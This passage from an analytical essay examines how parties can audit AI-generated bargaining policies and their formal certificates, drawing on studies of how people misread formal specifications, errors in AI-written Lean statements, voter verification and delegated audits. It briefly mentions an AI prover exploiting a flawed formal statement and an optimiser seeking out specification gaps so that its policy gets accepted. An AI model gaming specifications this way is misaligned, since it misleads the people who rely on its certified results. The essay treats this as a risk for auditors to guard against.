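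| Read the soundness theorem | University mathematics, plus a formal language if the proof is machine-checked | Follow the argument about the two means | Yes |
| Confirm the reward table | Knowledge of B's interests | Decide whether policy y is worth 0.6 a day to B | Only by questioning B |
| Judge the disagreement point | Knowledge of the alternatives to a deal | Estimate what the old machines would deliver | In part |
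| Judge the world model | Knowledge of the system, and statistics | Find out how much time switching between queues wastes | Yes |

The first two tasks are arithmetic, and a pocket calculator is enough for the cluster. The third is mathematics that a specialist can do once, and the result applies to every later policy. The remaining tasks depend on facts that are in neither the file nor the certificate.

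B's rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 for x, y and z describe which gambles B would accept. Since 0.6 is two thirds of the way from 0.2 to 0.8, B claims to be indifferent between interleaved queues and a single, permanent draw with a two-thirds chance of putting B's jobs first and a one-third chance of putting A's first. Suppose B is in fact indifferent when the chance of B's jobs going first is only one third. Then y is worth only 0.4 a day to B, or 4 in total. The true Nash solution is a coin toss between x and z, worth 5 to each party, but the certificate for y passes and B gets 4.

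Asking whether B would rather have interleaved queues or let a coin decide once and for all who goes first would have exposed the mistake. According to B's table, it should prefer the queues, but it actually prefers the coin. A manager who has never heard of a Markov decision process can answer this question.

B's fallback is partly a forecast. An auditor can't make that forecast by arithmetic alone, but can calculate how accurate it has to be. Since y remains the Nash solution as long as B's fallback is between −2 and 4, B's estimate of 2 can be two points too low or four points too high without affecting the policy.

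The same reasoning works for the world model, where y beats the coin toss as long as interleaving earns each party more than 0.5 a day. If daily output has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 36 trial days has a standard error of 0.05, which is usually small enough to tell 0.6 from 0.5. An engineer who knows some statistics can run that trial. But in the example with 1,000 states and 10 actions, 36 trials of every combination, at one a day, would take almost a thousand years, so someone has to judge most of that model from knowledge of how the system works.

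A large model also makes the reward table harder to confirm, because B cannot answer questions about 10,000 separate rewards. B will more likely write a rule, such as one point for every job finished by its deadline, and let a computer fill in the table. B, or whoever reads the rule for B, must then judge whether a few lines of formal text express what B wants.

### How well people read formal statements

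Researchers often say that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. None of them had tested it on people.

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers at MIT and some from research groups in formal methods. Each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting position and a rule that the blue team's plans had to follow, written as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants had to say whether every plan that followed the rule would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could follow it. They earned more for correct answers.

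Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues judged the rules correctly 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it could have expected to score 50 per cent. Participants usually recognised valid rules, but when a rule allowed losing plans they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but the 13 who knew them well were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most participants preferred the English version, but it did not improve their scores. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A reader could make the same mistake with a bargaining claim, which covers every available policy but is easy to confirm for the two or three that come to mind.

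Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, became interested in misunderstandings of temporal logic when a roboticist explained it incorrectly at a research talk and the audience did not notice. They used answers from a class of 90 students to develop their questions, then tested three more groups.

| Group | Errors when reading formulas | Errors when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
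| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used temporal logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students on a later course | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing temporal logic formulas was leaving out an "always". Parties who submit only reward tables do not need temporal logic, but B might add the condition that whenever one of its jobs arrives, the job eventually runs. Without the "always", the formula covers only a job that arrives on the first day, so a policy could ignore all of B's later jobs and still satisfy it.

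Participants in both studies received course credit, at most 50 dollars, or nothing. A party to a real agreement would have more time and more at stake, and might do better, but it would also face longer formulas.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested people whose situation was closer to that of the parties, since they knew the language and were reading statements written by an AI. They showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, a function and an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. The programmers correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the wrong ones, and were equally confident in both cases. One function returned the values that two lists share,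 without repeats. The wrong assertion for it failed whenever the first list contained a shared value twice. Only 10 per cent of those who saw it noticed the mistake, while 92 per cent accepted the correct version.

Explanations in English made no difference overall. Participants were less accurate with explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with complete ones, and more confident than with no explanation. Experience did not predict accuracy either, so B would gain little from hiring a more senior programmer for this kind of reading. Looking for counterexamples may help more. In a follow-up with ten programmers who thought aloud, those who rejected an assertion had usually worked through an input on which it failed. Programmers in the main study spent little more than two minutes on each question, and those who caught a wrong assertion took longer than those who accepted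 it.

### Formal statements written by AI

An AI will probably write many of the formal statements that parties have to read, and even specialists miss mistakes in them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand, and reviewed every translation in depth. Two AI models then audited the files in three passes. The audits found nothing significant in 32 files, an assumption missing from the published paper in 7, and a mistake in the Lean statement in 11. A bargaining claim is much easier to state than most of these theorems, but few parties have a team of mathematicians.

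Someone can prove a theorem about a formal statement without noticing that the statement is wrong. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports errors in 22 of 300 Lean problems. A human reviewer found 21 of them, and work on a proof exposed the other. Before the review, somebody had proved theorems about nine of the faulty specifications. An AI may also find and exploit a mistake before any reader notices it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof for a formal version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until then. An optimiser trying to get its policy accepted would have good reason to look for such gaps.

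The length of a statement is a poor guide to the work of reading it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines a large release of formal proofs in which the statements a person has to read make up 0.263 per cent of the Lean code. But the 38 theorems depend on 218 custom definitions, even though every file imports the standard library, and a reader has to compare each definition with its usual meaning. The parties can avoid much of this work by insisting on established definitions of policies, expected values and discounting wherever a public library contains them.

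The closest field to bargaining in which people do this work is the mathematics of markets and mechanisms. *EconCSLib* (2026) presents a Lean library for such results and reports that most problems so far have come from matching the formal statement to the paper. For example, a statement may assume what it should prove. A soundness theorem that assumed "the proposed policy is optimal" would be true of any checker. The library's dashboard shows each formal statement next to the original, along with an English version that an AI wrote from the Lean code alone.

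AI reviewers look useful for this. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI judge accepted 116 Lean statements, and people found 111 of them faithful to the original text. People also found 16 of the 74 statements it rejected faithful, but a party can catch unnecessary rejections with a second reading. Better models still need review. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that verification tools accepted stronger models' specifications more often, without a matching gain in faithfulness. B should choose the reviewing model itself and ask it to look for flaws in the statement, not to explain it.

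B could also skip the formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program works out a temporal rule by asking its user to label example sequences as acceptable or not, much as the coin question tested B's reward for y. Nobody has tried the method on people yet.

### Do people check when they can?

In elections, most people who could run a check have no training and little to gain individually from doing so. Helios, an internet voting system, lets voters test whether it encrypts their choices correctly by having it open a trial ballot, which they then cannot cast. Participants who did this in the study behind *User Experience Design for E-Voting* (2021) did not understand why they could not cast the ballot they had just checked, and many participants thought verification was useless. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*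 reports that in a preliminary study of three systems, including Helios, a significant number of voters failed to cast a vote at all, and many of them believed they had.

*Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015) reports a survey of people who had voted electronically in a state election in Victoria, Australia. About 40 per cent said they were likely to check their receipt on the electoral commission's website, but this doesn't show how many did. More than half wrongly believed that the receipt revealed their vote. Only a quarter of those worried about electronic voting believed this, which suggests that suspicious people learn more about the checks.

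Estonian voters can confirm with a smartphone app that the system received their internet votes correctly. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* warns that the word "verify" overstates what this check proves, because only official procedures protect the count. A party that relies on the operator's own checking page must likewise trust the operator for anything the page does not check.

The owners of a cluster are in a better position than voters, since there are only two of them and B loses one point out of six if a certificate is false. A workforce or a town that is one of the parties would be more like an electorate. Both kinds of party may become complacent. According to *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, some voters check at first out of curiosity, then stop once they trust the system. A party that receives a new policy every month could also stop checking after a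 year of valid certificates. Its computer can keep running the checker, but no program will detect that its reward table no longer reflects its business.

### Delegating the audit

A party need not perform every task itself. B can hire an engineer, several small parties can pay for a common watchdog, or they can choose among competing verifiers by reputation. Dolev, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2011) designed a system of the last kind in *Rationality authority for provable rational behavior*. The inventor of a game recommends a way of playing it, which may be too hard for the players to work out, and supplies a checkable proof that the recommendation is an equilibrium. The players then rely on verification procedures with good reputations, and some of these procedures do not reveal private preferences.

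The roles correspond closely to the ones here, with the optimiser as the inventor, the policy as its advice and the certificate as the proof. But a verifier's reputation is only a useful guide if its mistakes come to light. B cannot tell from the policy alone that it got too little, so a verifier that accepts everything might keep a good reputation for years. If the input file is public, anyone can recheck old certificates and expose such a verifier. If submissions are private, the parties could occasionally test the verifier with a claim they know is false, such as the coin toss in the original example.

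Delegating an audit also costs money, and the price does not fall when a party has less at stake. B loses one point when A's fallback is raised to 5. If an audit costs more than that point is worth to B, B is better off not auditing, and A can rely on B not to audit. A joint fund could pay for an expert of each party's choice. The operator should not control the fund, because experts who depend on the operator for future work have a reason to accept the claim they are checking.

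The harm a captured expert can do depends on the task. If B's expert accepts a false certificate, anyone with the file can later identify the line that fails. If the expert calls a world model "reasonable", there is no calculation to recheck, so a second opinion matters more. An expert who helps B fill in its reward table also learns how badly B needs a deal, much as Goethe's lawyer knew his minimum price.

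One careful party can protect the rest, as when a tutor noticed that Boston was wrongly keeping students out of its exam schools. If twenty parties each have a one in ten chance of running a checker, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. But only the party itself can notice an error in its own reward table, such as 0.06 typed instead of 0.6. If only one party in ten reviews its table, eighteen of the twenty tables go unreviewed on average.

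The 88 per cent matters only if a single valid complaint stops the policy. For arithmetic, the rule that a rejection must name a line already gives a lone checker that power. An objection to the world model cannot name a line, so the parties could agree in advance that it leads to a trial run or to a review by an engineer whom the objecting party chooses. Otherwise a small party may be right about the model and have no recourse except to walk away.

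### The objection that the proof is the easy part

Critics of formal guarantees say the hard part is the world model and the specification. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several such objections. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible, and points out that even a valid proof could become irrelevant if physicists revised the theory it rests on. Others quoted there think hard guarantees are impossible for fallible systems in unpredictable environments.

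Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to doubts about the world model. A model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. If an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit.

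The first reply works better for safety than for bargaining. If the parties know only that interleaving earns each of them between 0.45 and 0.6 a day, a limit on harm just becomes looser. But the Nash solution is the coin toss if the true figure is below 0.5 and y if it is above, so no policy is the Nash solution throughout the range. The most anyone can certify is a minimum value for each policy. The coin toss is worth 5 to each party whatever the figure, and y is worth at least 4.5.

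The second reply shows that an accurate model can exist, perhaps inside the AI, but it doesn't show that B could judge the model. Explicit assumptions help only people who can assess them. Dalrymple and colleagues implicitly accept this in their separate scale for world models, where level 3 requires human experts in the field to audit the whole model. The footnote about the simple verifier code therefore applies only to checking the proof, and specialists still have to audit the model.

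They answer that most other approaches to AI safety need specifications too, and that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and generate cases in which two candidates differ. The coin question is such a case for two versions of B's table, one with 0.6 for y and one with 0.4. The parties could use this idea today, since an AI would only have to find the question and B would answer it.

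Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they thought the two hard steps were generating the code and proving that it meets the specification. Both have since become easier. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at such proofs for existing code had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. By October 2026, seven weeks after Browning and colleagues put their 50 theorems on a public leaderboard, people using AI provers had submitted accepted proofs of 40. Browning and colleagues had needed ten months to write the statements, and still got 11 wrong.
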